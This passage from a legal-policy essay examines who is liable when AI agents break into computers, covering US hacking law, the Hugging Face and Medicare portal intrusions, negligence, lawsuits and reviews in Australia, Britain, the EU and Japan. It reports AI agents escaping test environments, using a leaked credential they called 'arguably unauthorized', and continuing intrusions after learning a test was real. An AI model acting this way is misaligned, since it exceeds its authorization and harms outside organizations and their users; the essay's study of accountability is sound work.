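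The CFAA also lets victims sue for damage or loss. Hugging Face could probably show a loss, because the act counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as one. But it would also have to prove a violation of the act, so a civil suit has the same problem with intent.

### Replacing "agent" with "employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked a Senate subcommittee on September 30 to imagine the published reports on what happened at OpenAI with "AI agent" replaced by "OpenAI employee". Johnson quotes him as saying the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

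Ohm's test shows well how serious the conduct was. It also adds intent, the element that a prosecutor lacks. American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do at work, partly by attributing an employee's intent to the company, but it has no settled way to attribute an AI agent's "intent" to anyone.

Ohm seems to accept this. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the hearing, Ohm thinks it is hard to hold anyone responsible under current law when no human intended the crime. He and Bailey disagree less than the quotations suggest, because Bailey was asked about charges under today's statute, while Ohm was telling legislators why the result looks wrong.

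Substituting a human employee for the AI agent gives different answers for different break-ins. While using a leaked Hugging Face credential, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. An employee who wrote that in an email would struggle to claim an innocent mistake. An Anthropic employee whose manager had told her that everything was a simulation would have a decent defense, at least until she realized it wasn't. If she stopped at that point, as the research model did, she might well escape conviction, but if she kept going, as Opus 4.7 did, she might not.

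### What does a company know after the first break-in?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know its agents could do this. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, a repeat is at least "knowing". Calo likewise says it shouldn't be hard to prove that a company could have anticipated a similar attack "now that it's begun to happen".

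Ignorance is now a poor excuse, but knowing that a break-in may happen is different from knowing that one is happening. Anthropic now knows that six of its 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, ended in a break-in. A delivery company also knows that its vans will probably hit somebody this year, but that doesn't make each collision intentional. Repetition makes it much easier to prove carelessness or recklessness. It helps less in proving a CFAA violation, which requires intentional access to a particular computer.

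When the company learned of each incident also matters. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, but the company found out only in July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this activity was. Even so, OpenAI had more reason to expect trouble in July than Anthropic had in April.

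### Will anyone prosecute?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gives priority to CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", and it mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. This seems overstated, because an order about priorities can make a prosecution more likely but can't change what a prosecutor has to prove, and it doesn't help a private plaintiff.

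Officials have shown little interest in bringing a case against the developers. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, the Associated Press reported. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. At that point the FBI hadn't announced any investigation.

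### Amazon v. Perplexity: agents with a human client

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued, and Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction after finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA and California's equivalent. According to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, she found that Perplexity had continued after Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and had deliberately evaded Amazon's technical blocks.

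On August 5 a federal appeals court ruled against Amazon, finding it unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Truth on the Market, a blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, had expected Amazon to win the appeal.

The *Perplexity* ruling has little bearing on the Hugging Face break-in, because different legal elements are in dispute. Perplexity plainly meant its agents to enter Amazon's site, and customers had asked them to, so the dispute was about authorization. Nobody with any right to Hugging Face's systems had invited the agents, and the dispute there is about intent. A company couldn't defend an uninvited break-in by citing *Perplexity*.

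The blog argues more broadly that the CFAA is the wrong law for such disputes, as Dickinson's criticism of the act also suggests. It favors older principles of property and contract. Those might work for Amazon, which can set terms for its shoppers. Contract law is less useful to Hugging Face against agents that never agreed to any terms.

### Negligence

Negligence is the most natural claim for a victim because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the break-in. The Independent Tribune says lawsuits would most likely depend on whether the AI company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm.

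A court would probably find that a company testing a hacking tool near the internet owes a duty of care, because Judge Conway's reasoning about foreseeable risks in *Garcia* also applies there.

The companies' own reports contain much of the evidence on breach of duty. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. It also says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, which is commendable but describes how it runs internal reviews and doesn't concede liability. OpenAI would have to explain why it kept testing after the warnings in May and June.

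Other parties may share the blame, including Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using. Claude got into some of its targets through weak passwords, and a defendant would say that those victims should have had better ones. A court could divide responsibility among the parties, as the jury did in the Tesla case.

Damage may be the weakest element of a negligence claim. Hugging Face had to do expensive work to investigate the attack and secure its systems, but courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that had lost customers because of a nearby gas leak. Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered with its own servers and data. Customers whose data the agents only copied would find that harder to argue.

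These legal claims matter only if victims sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he has no plans to, although he has complained about agents whose creators aren't accountable for what the agents do. Two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic told them. Otherwise they would have had a good claim without knowing it. Mandatory reports have partly closed this kind of enforcement gap for driverless cars.

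### The tiger and its cage

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the models to a tiger. He told the Associated Press that if you own a tiger and don't lock the cage, you are responsible for what it does, even if you didn't intend it.

Nelson's comparison is better than he perhaps realized. He was describing negligence, where the owner is at fault for the missing lock. But the common law has traditionally held owners of wild animals strictly liable, so they must pay for a mauling even if the lock was excellent. Courts treat blasting and some other abnormally dangerous activities the same way, partly because no amount of care makes them safe.

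Even careful testing may not prevent AI agents from harming outsiders. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate that risk. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, and the organization its agents attacked bears the losses even though it never agreed to take part in the test.

Whether testing AI agents is abnormally dangerous depends partly on facts that the incidents leave open. Anthropic's break-ins look preventable, since someone could have checked whether the machines were online. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about, which is better evidence that care can't prevent every break-in, though OpenAI also had warnings it could have acted on. The social value of the tests would count against strict liability, because companies run them to find out what their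 models can do before releasing them.

There is still a good case for strict liability here. The developer chooses to run the test, benefits from it and can insure against the damage, while the victim can do little except improve its security. If the cost made companies run fewer dangerous tests, or run them on better-isolated machines, that would be mostly good. But a judge who imposed strict liability would be making new law, and Calo may be right that most judges won't.

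### Product liability and the FTC

Strict product liability is a poor fit because the claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is hard to treat as a defective product. The claim would be much stronger if a customer bought a finished agent that then hacked someone else. The victim could sue the customer, who could in turn pursue the developer, as a shop that sells a faulty heater can pursue the manufacturer.

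Some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested the FTC could treat these hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice and fine the developers. Fines are unlikely for a first breach, as with DoNotPay. An unfairness claim would also require substantial injury. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which may not be enough for an agency that has just abandoned the Rytr case.

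A deception claim looks more promising. American authorities have sued companies for overstating their security, and an agency can check a statement such as "we test our models in sealed environments." The FTC doesn't appear to have brought such a case, but California has.

### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

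"Causes to be accessed" fits the facts better than the CFAA's wording, because OpenAI started the agents. The word "knowingly" is still a problem. LASST says OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, but a court may want proof that the company knew they were entering Hugging Face. LASST will presumably also have to show that it has the right to sue over a break-in at somebody else's company.

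The group suing OpenAI wants a court order to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The court doesn't appear to have issued any ruling in the case as of early December.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. He sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

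The state avoids the question of criminal intent. Its deception claim is fairly conventional. OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, and the state says the company didn't provide them. Bonta doesn't need a new legal theory if he can prove that OpenAI made these promises and broke them.

Public nuisance is a riskier claim. It covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as by blocking a road or polluting a river. California courts have allowed it against companies that promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in a case about opioids. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the public has a shared right to reasonably safe computer networks and that OpenAI's testing threatens it. If he succeeded, he could get an order that changes how OpenAI runs its tests, which damages would not do directly.

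The penalties may be modest. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so the total would be $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. It could be far larger if the judge counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point about fairness, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all had break-ins. But it's a weak legal defense; a driver can't get out of a speeding ticket by pointing at other cars. The argument could even hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every major lab has identified is foreseeable.

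### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same problem as the CFAA. Its basic offense requires a person to intend to secure unauthorized access, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks that intent was missing here. The Act also makes it an offense to recklessly impair a computer, but only if the defendant knows that what they are doing is unauthorized. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the firm identifies a possible gap in the law and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm to computers.

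The EU has an AI-specific statute, the AI Act, which requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

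But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the break-ins because they happened during tests. If those lawyers are right, the duty to reduce risk doesn't apply at the stage when companies deliberately run their models with fewer safeguards.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It's a stretch to apply that phrase to a test that reached the real world by accident, though the rule's purpose would support it. One of the OpenAI models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, also seems to have been on the market already, so the exemption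 would be weaker for it than for an unreleased model.

OpenAI and Anthropic could add that the break-ins happened before the AI Office had enforcement powers. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. So a company's lawyers face similar uncertainty in the EU and the US, even though the EU legislated first.

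### The proposed repairs

California closed one gap in its liability law before the break-ins. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on the bill.

AB 316 bars companies from defending themselves by claiming that the AI acted autonomously, a defense that probably wouldn't have worked anyway. Air Canada tried a version of it over its chatbot, and the tribunal rejected it without relying on a special statute. Companies can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame. Plaintiffs must also still prove every element of their claims. If a law requires LASST to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, OpenAI can deny knowing without claiming that the AI acted autonomously.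 AB 316 slightly reduces legal uncertainty with little downside, but it doesn't close the gap in hacking law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have gone after that gap directly. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking, both criminally and in civil suits. 葉 summarizes the main provisions:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
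- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

The developer rule is sensible for civil suits. Courts would focus on whether the safeguards were good enough, which is what matters, without having to find a human who wanted the break-in. The rule goes too far for criminal cases, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Imprisoning engineers for a mistake they failed to notice would also discourage candid reviews like the one Anthropic published. It would be fairer to require that someone knew of the risk and ignored it, which would still cover a company that carries on after clear warnings.

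Bailey doubts that changing the CFAA would help, partly because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. The senators could answer that objection by removing the mention of AI from their text. An offense of recklessly releasing software that breaks into other people's computers would cover both AI agents and badly designed worms. Prosecutors could not use an amendment to punish the July break-ins, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

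The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Congress could instead exempt AI labs from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the labs were asking for an exemption, which he opposed.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue, Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The act is meant to resolve doubt about whether people can recover damages from a developer they never dealt with, which is a real uncertainty, especially for purely financial losses. But a victim like Hugging Face already has a plausible claim and doesn't want to bring it, so the act would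 mostly help smaller victims who can't afford to bring a test case.

### Coverage gap or legal uncertainty?

| Law | Finding | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | A company that didn't intend its agents' break-in probably commits no offense | Coverage gap in criminal law |
| CFAA, after repeated incidents | Nobody knows whether awareness of the risk can amount to intent | Legal uncertainty |
| CFAA, agents acting for users | The appeals court favored Perplexity, but only on a preliminary injunction | Legal uncertainty |
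| California's computer-crime law | "Causes to be accessed" fits, but "knowingly" may not | Legal uncertainty |
| Negligence | Probably applies, with doubts about purely financial loss | Legal uncertainty |
| Strict liability | No court has treated AI testing as abnormally dangerous | Legal uncertainty |
| Product liability | Doesn't reach a model that nobody sold | Coverage gap, which negligence mostly fills |
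| FTC Act, unfairness | The injury to consumers may be too small | Legal uncertainty |
| Public nuisance | A new use of an old and flexible claim | Legal uncertainty |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | The basic offense requires intended access | Coverage gap in criminal law |
| EU AI Act | Lawyers disagree about the research exemption | Legal uncertainty |

California's deception claim belongs in neither category, because the law is clear enough and the dispute is mainly about what OpenAI said and did.

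The two criminal-law entries could change. If a judge accepted the Ballard Spahr theory, what looks like a gap in the CFAA would prove to be uncertainty. That is unlikely soon, because prosecutors would first have to bring a charge that a former head of the relevant unit wouldn't bring. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) also observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and thinks Congress may need to act.

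The gap in criminal law matters less if hacking law is mainly meant to compensate victims. A legislator with that aim could reasonably wait for the California cases before writing new rules. But one who thinks reckless testing should be a crime has no reason to wait, because a ruling on negligence or public nuisance won't make it one.

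## What have official reviews of existing law found?

Several governments have reviewed how well their own laws deal with AI. Most reviewers concluded that liability and consumer law need only modest changes, while those who looked at criminal law or safety regulation found bigger problems. Australia is the most useful case because its government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing law, and about six months later an OpenAI agent broke into one of the government's websites.

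### Australia's test for new AI rules

In *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, a set of three research papers from 2024, Australia's Productivity Commission argued that technology-neutral laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and negligence already applied to many uses of AI. "Before jumping to new AI-specific laws, we should examine existing regulations," said Stephen King, one of its commissioners. He expected AI to expose gaps in those regulations, but thought that legislating before the gaps appeared could put Australia out of step with other countries. The commission worried that AI suppliers might then bypass Australia because its market is fairly small.

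In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The proposal would also have covered the most capable general-purpose models.

In an interim report of August 2025, the Productivity Commission asked the government to hold off. It made three main recommendations on AI regulation:

- Complete, publish and act on the reviews of gaps in current law, and start any that are missing.
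- Pause the mandatory guardrails until those reviews are finished.
- Write AI-specific rules only as a last resort, when existing frameworks can't be adapted well enough and a technology-neutral rule isn't feasible.

The commission also set out the questions a reviewer should ask when looking for gaps in the law. Suppose rental agents start using software to rank apartment applicants. The reviewer would first find out how agents use it, then how much risk it adds. Human agents discriminate too, so only the extra harm counts. Next, the reviewer would ask whether discrimination law already covers that harm, perhaps with clearer guidance or more inspectors. If it doesn't, legislators could amend it, for instance by giving every rejected applicant a right to reasons. They would write a rule about ranking software only if these measures didn't work.

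Most of this is sensible, including the comparison with human agents, which people who write about AI harms often skip. The last-resort test is more troublesome because a good drafter can nearly always avoid the word "AI", so a strict reader would rarely find a neutral rule infeasible. The pause also had no deadline, so a government could extend it just by reviewing slowly.

Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that researches AI safety, replied that AI is unlike the technologies this routine was made for. The objection has some force, because a sector-by-sector review works well when a technology's uses are fairly stable and each regulator can watch its own field and report what its rules miss. An update can give a general-purpose model a new ability that becomes available in every sector at once, so a reviewer may spend a year auditing a version that has since been replaced. An AI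 agent may also act in ways nobody chose, in a field where nobody thought it was operating.

But people who write rules in advance also have to predict the technology. General-purpose models, for example, arrived when the EU was halfway through its work on the AI Act. Gradient's point is a better argument for repeating the reviews often than for any particular list of guardrails.

### Three reviews and a plan

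The government's 2024–25 budget funded reviews of consumer, copyright and health law, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025).

Treasury published a discussion paper on AI and consumer law in October 2024 and its final report in October 2025. It concluded that the Australian Consumer Law could broadly handle AI products and services, but that a few points needed clarifying. An earlier case makes this conclusion plausible. In 2020 a federal court found, under existing consumer law, that the hotel website Trivago had misled customers about finding them the cheapest room, because its algorithm gave a lot of weight to how much booking sites paid it. Trivago later had to pay A$44.7 million.

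Australian consumer law also lists computer software among "goods". This only partly answers the question Judge Conway had to work out for herself in the Character.AI case, because a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers may still be a service.

The health department was less satisfied, reporting that the government's consultations had shown the current regulatory system to be "not fit for purpose". That remark was about AI regulation generally as well as about hospitals. Another department found in the same year that existing law was in decent shape, but the two were looking at different laws, and both may have been right.

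In December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws and regulators and left out the ten guardrails, though it provided for an AI Safety Institute to study the most advanced models. Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reported that the plan mentioned "the need for legislation to keep up" with technology. It also reported that the government had spent almost A$200,000 looking for experts to sit on an AI advisory body, then scrapped the body within months of announcing it. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still treated established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

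In the three funded reviews, officials looked for gaps in the law where they expected AI to hurt people as shoppers, patients and authors. None of the reviews was about hacking.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. This time it got in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament:

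| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the break-in, after reviewing "billions" of agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email about 36 hours later |
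| September 15 | The agency confirms that the flaw exists |
| September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

In its warning email, which it wrote with the help of AI, OpenAI said the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that it took patients' records. The agent also entered three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

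The direct harm was small. The portal mostly serves researchers who want aggregate statistics, and the information taken from it has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Albanese fairly called the direct implications "minor". He was also right to call the incident "completely unacceptable", because the government learned of the intrusion 83 days after it happened, from the company responsible.

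Some of the response needed no new law. Within a week of the announcement, the government told departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI apologized, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal controls to a parliamentary committee in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

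### Did OpenAI break Australian law?

Albanese said at first that an inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thought Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". But in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie said AI agents are "a poor fit" for the obvious offense, unauthorized access to restricted data. As in the United States, a prosecutor would have to prove the state of mind of whoever deployed the agent.

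The offense, in Australia's Criminal Code, has three main elements:

- The defendant caused unauthorized access to restricted data, or unauthorized modification of it.
- The defendant intended to cause that access or modification.
- The defendant knew that it was unauthorized.

The first is easier to prove than in the United States, because under the code a person "causes" access by substantially contributing to it, as whoever started the agent arguably did. The data may not have been "restricted" (protected by an access control system), since the agent came in through the public interface. Intent and knowledge are the hardest to prove, as under the CFAA.

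Prosecutors in Australia have one argument that they lack in America. The code lets them prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the relevant law. They might argue that a company has such a culture if it lets AI agents operate online without safeguards. However, tolerating a risk of break-ins isn't quite the same as tolerating break-ins, and the rule was designed for companies whose employees commit the offense. The law is therefore uncertain at best, and it has a coverage gap if the culture argument fails.

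Nobody seems likely to settle whether OpenAI broke the law. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the company will not face criminal penalties over the incident. When a reporter asked Albanese whether that was because OpenAI hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

The delay exposes a clearer gap in the law. Australia already has several duties to report security incidents, all of which fall on the victim. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyberattacks within hours or days, organizations that lose personal information must notify the people affected if serious harm is likely, and many businesses that pay a ransom must tell the government. Putting the duty on the victim makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who can't be expected to report the crime. But OpenAI knew about this break-in and Services Australia didn't, and none of those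 duties appears to have required OpenAI to report it.

### What the rapid review recommended

The government commissioned what it called a rapid review, which took less than seven weeks. Under the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), the review was to assess whether existing arrangements were fit for purpose, and in particular whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" were sufficient and effective.

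On November 10 the department published 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Bot Mutiny quotes the most relevant ones. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering "misaligned behaviour" (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as hacks by AI agents. The fourth suggests protecting companies that report, much as Australian law already limits what officials may do with information that cyberattack victims volunteer.

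The eighth is for officials to explore criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offense. The offense would apply to a company that develops an AI model that causes harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The second idea has precedents in bribery law. Britain has punished companies for failing to prevent bribery since 2011, and Australia adopted its own version for foreign bribery in 2024. Prosecutors had found it hard to prove that anyone at headquarters intended the bribe. Under the new offense, they only have to show that someone working for the company paid it for the company's benefit, and the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Proving intent is similarly difficult in cases involving AI agents, and the proposed solution is similar. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said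 there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

This offense, like the one in the American senators' bill, could cover all software instead of only AI. Under the Productivity Commission's test, that technology-neutral version should come first. A duty to report misaligned behavior is harder to write neutrally, because the idea of misalignment makes little sense for ordinary software.

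Walsh doubts that fines would work on companies this rich and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. The recommendations do not specify who would be punished or how severely.

The government went further than the recommendations. It plans an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties", and a law to be introduced in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, ministers are considering six obligations for AI companies:

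- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

None of this is law yet. Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits a government to very little, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published document neither creates a duty nor sets a start date for one. If another company's agent had entered the same portal in early December 2026, that company would have been as free not to disclose it as OpenAI was in August.

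The government has also kept the review's findings secret. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold details of government networks, but a poor one to withhold an analysis of the Criminal Code. Without that analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers thought that OpenAI had committed no offense or only that nobody could prove one, and those two findings call for different laws. The defense minister, Richard Marles, did disclose one favorable finding, saying the report made clear that Australia's cybersecurity protections were "really good".

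### Did the method work?

Supporters of applying existing law first can cite Australia's experience. Australia waited for evidence, and the first serious incident did little damage. Officials then compared the facts with current law, found that it lacked a reporting duty and that an existing offense didn't fit, and proposed changes within two months. A government that had legislated in 2024 might have written long rules about hiring software without considering a research agent in a statistics portal.

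A critic can use the same facts to argue that Australia was lucky. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the breach as exposing a series of gaps in the country's cyber defenses, and experts called for stronger rules. If the agent had reached patients' records, the absence of any duty to report would have looked much worse, and the government would still have had no clear offense to charge and no way to create one afterwards for the same incident.

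The abandoned guardrails are weak support for the critic's argument. They were proposed in September 2024 and, given how long the EU and Colorado took to put their laws into effect, might well not have been in force by June 2026. It's also unclear whether they would have applied to a foreign company's unreleased internal agent.

A simple reporting duty would have shortened the delay only partly. OpenAI seems to have recorded the break-in about 54 days after it happened. If the law had required OpenAI to report it within three days of recording it, Australia would have known after about 57 days instead of 83. To shorten the delay further, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely while they were running, and the government would have had to pass the message on faster, since it took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office.

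The critic is right on the more basic point that these legal gaps could have been found before the break-in. Lawyers had been writing for years about the problem that a hacking offense requires intent, which an AI agent does not have in the eyes of the law. A reviewer could have found this quickly by reading the Criminal Code, and a reviewer of the reporting duties could have noticed that they all fall on victims. The Productivity Commission had said that missing gap reviews should start immediately, and the hacking offense and the reporting duties would have been good subjects for them. The country was unprepared mostly because it had carried out only part of the method it had adopted.

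It is unclear whether Australia still follows that method. In July, before it knew of the breach, its government promised laws on copyright and on data centers' use of power and water (The Jakarta Post, *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI*, 2026). It also set up an Office of AI to coordinate policy (Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres*, 2026). But the government had not abandoned existing law, since its AI safety priorities that month included general consumer law and a duty of care for online services (Carolino, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, 2026).

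The six obligations go well beyond the gaps the Medicare incident revealed. Rapid notification directly addresses those gaps, and security controls arguably do too, but a duty to publish a safety framework has little to do with them. There may be good reasons for that duty, but the government would need to look beyond this audit for them.

### Britain rewrites the law of driving

British ministers asked for a review of driving law in 2018, when the country had almost no self-driving cars and no incidents of its own to study. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, held three public consultations and published 75 recommendations in January 2022.

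The reviewers went through existing law to identify what it took for granted about drivers. Many rules were written for a human who watches the road, obeys signals and can go to prison. An American case had already shown the effect of leaving that assumption unexamined. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

The commissions recommended separating the person in the driving seat from the company behind the system. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which follows most of their scheme:

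- A car may count as self-driving only if the government authorizes it, after testing it against a standard based on careful and competent human drivers.
- Each authorized car has a company that answers for how it drives, and that can face fines or lose the authorization.
- A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but keeps other responsibilities, such as insurance.
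- A company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or incomplete safety information, and faces heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously hurt.

Under rules like these, the officers in San Bruno would have known who was responsible for the U-turn, and Cruise would have had a stronger reason to disclose the dragging.

The commissions were much less worried about compensation. A 2018 act already required a car's insurer to pay people hurt by a self-driving car, and let the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. The commissioners thought this was good enough for now. Their review therefore found a large gap in criminal and regulatory law but only a small one in civil liability.

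This is the most thorough of these reviews and also one of the slowest. Ministers planned to have the act fully in force in the second half of 2027, nine years after they asked for advice. The delay was tolerable because the government could keep driverless cars off ordinary roads in the meantime, but nobody could have held back chatbots for that long.

### Guidance from Britain and Japan

Some reviewers set out only to explain the law. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. The taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that is respected in the legal industry but has no power to make law. Its statement starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, so the responsible party must always be a person or a company. Ordinary legal principles, mainly negligence, determine which one.

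A statement like this can matter even though it isn't binding. In 2019 the same taskforce said that English law could treat cryptoassets as property, and a High Court judge adopted its reasoning within weeks. For a company deciding whether to insure an AI product, an early and careful opinion may be more useful than a late judgment. But the taskforce can't fill gaps in the law. It is doubtful whether software sold on its own counts as a "product" under Britain's product-liability act of 1987, and explaining the act won't make it clear. The Law Commission has since begun a separate project on product liability.

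Japan's economy ministry also convened a study group in 2025 to work out how current civil liability rules apply when AI causes harm, and issued guidance for companies and their lawyers. Japan passed an AI law that year, but it mostly promotes the technology and contains no penalties, so compensation still depends on the general rules. The Civil Code makes people pay for harm they cause intentionally or negligently. The Product Liability Act covers only movable goods, so people can use it if they are hurt by a robot with bad software, but generally not if they are hurt by the same software on a website.

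That line is hard to justify, and guidance can only clarify where it is. Still, Japan's approach is an inexpensive way to deal with legal uncertainty, particularly in a country where people sue less often than Americans and test cases arise slowly.

### The EU's two directives

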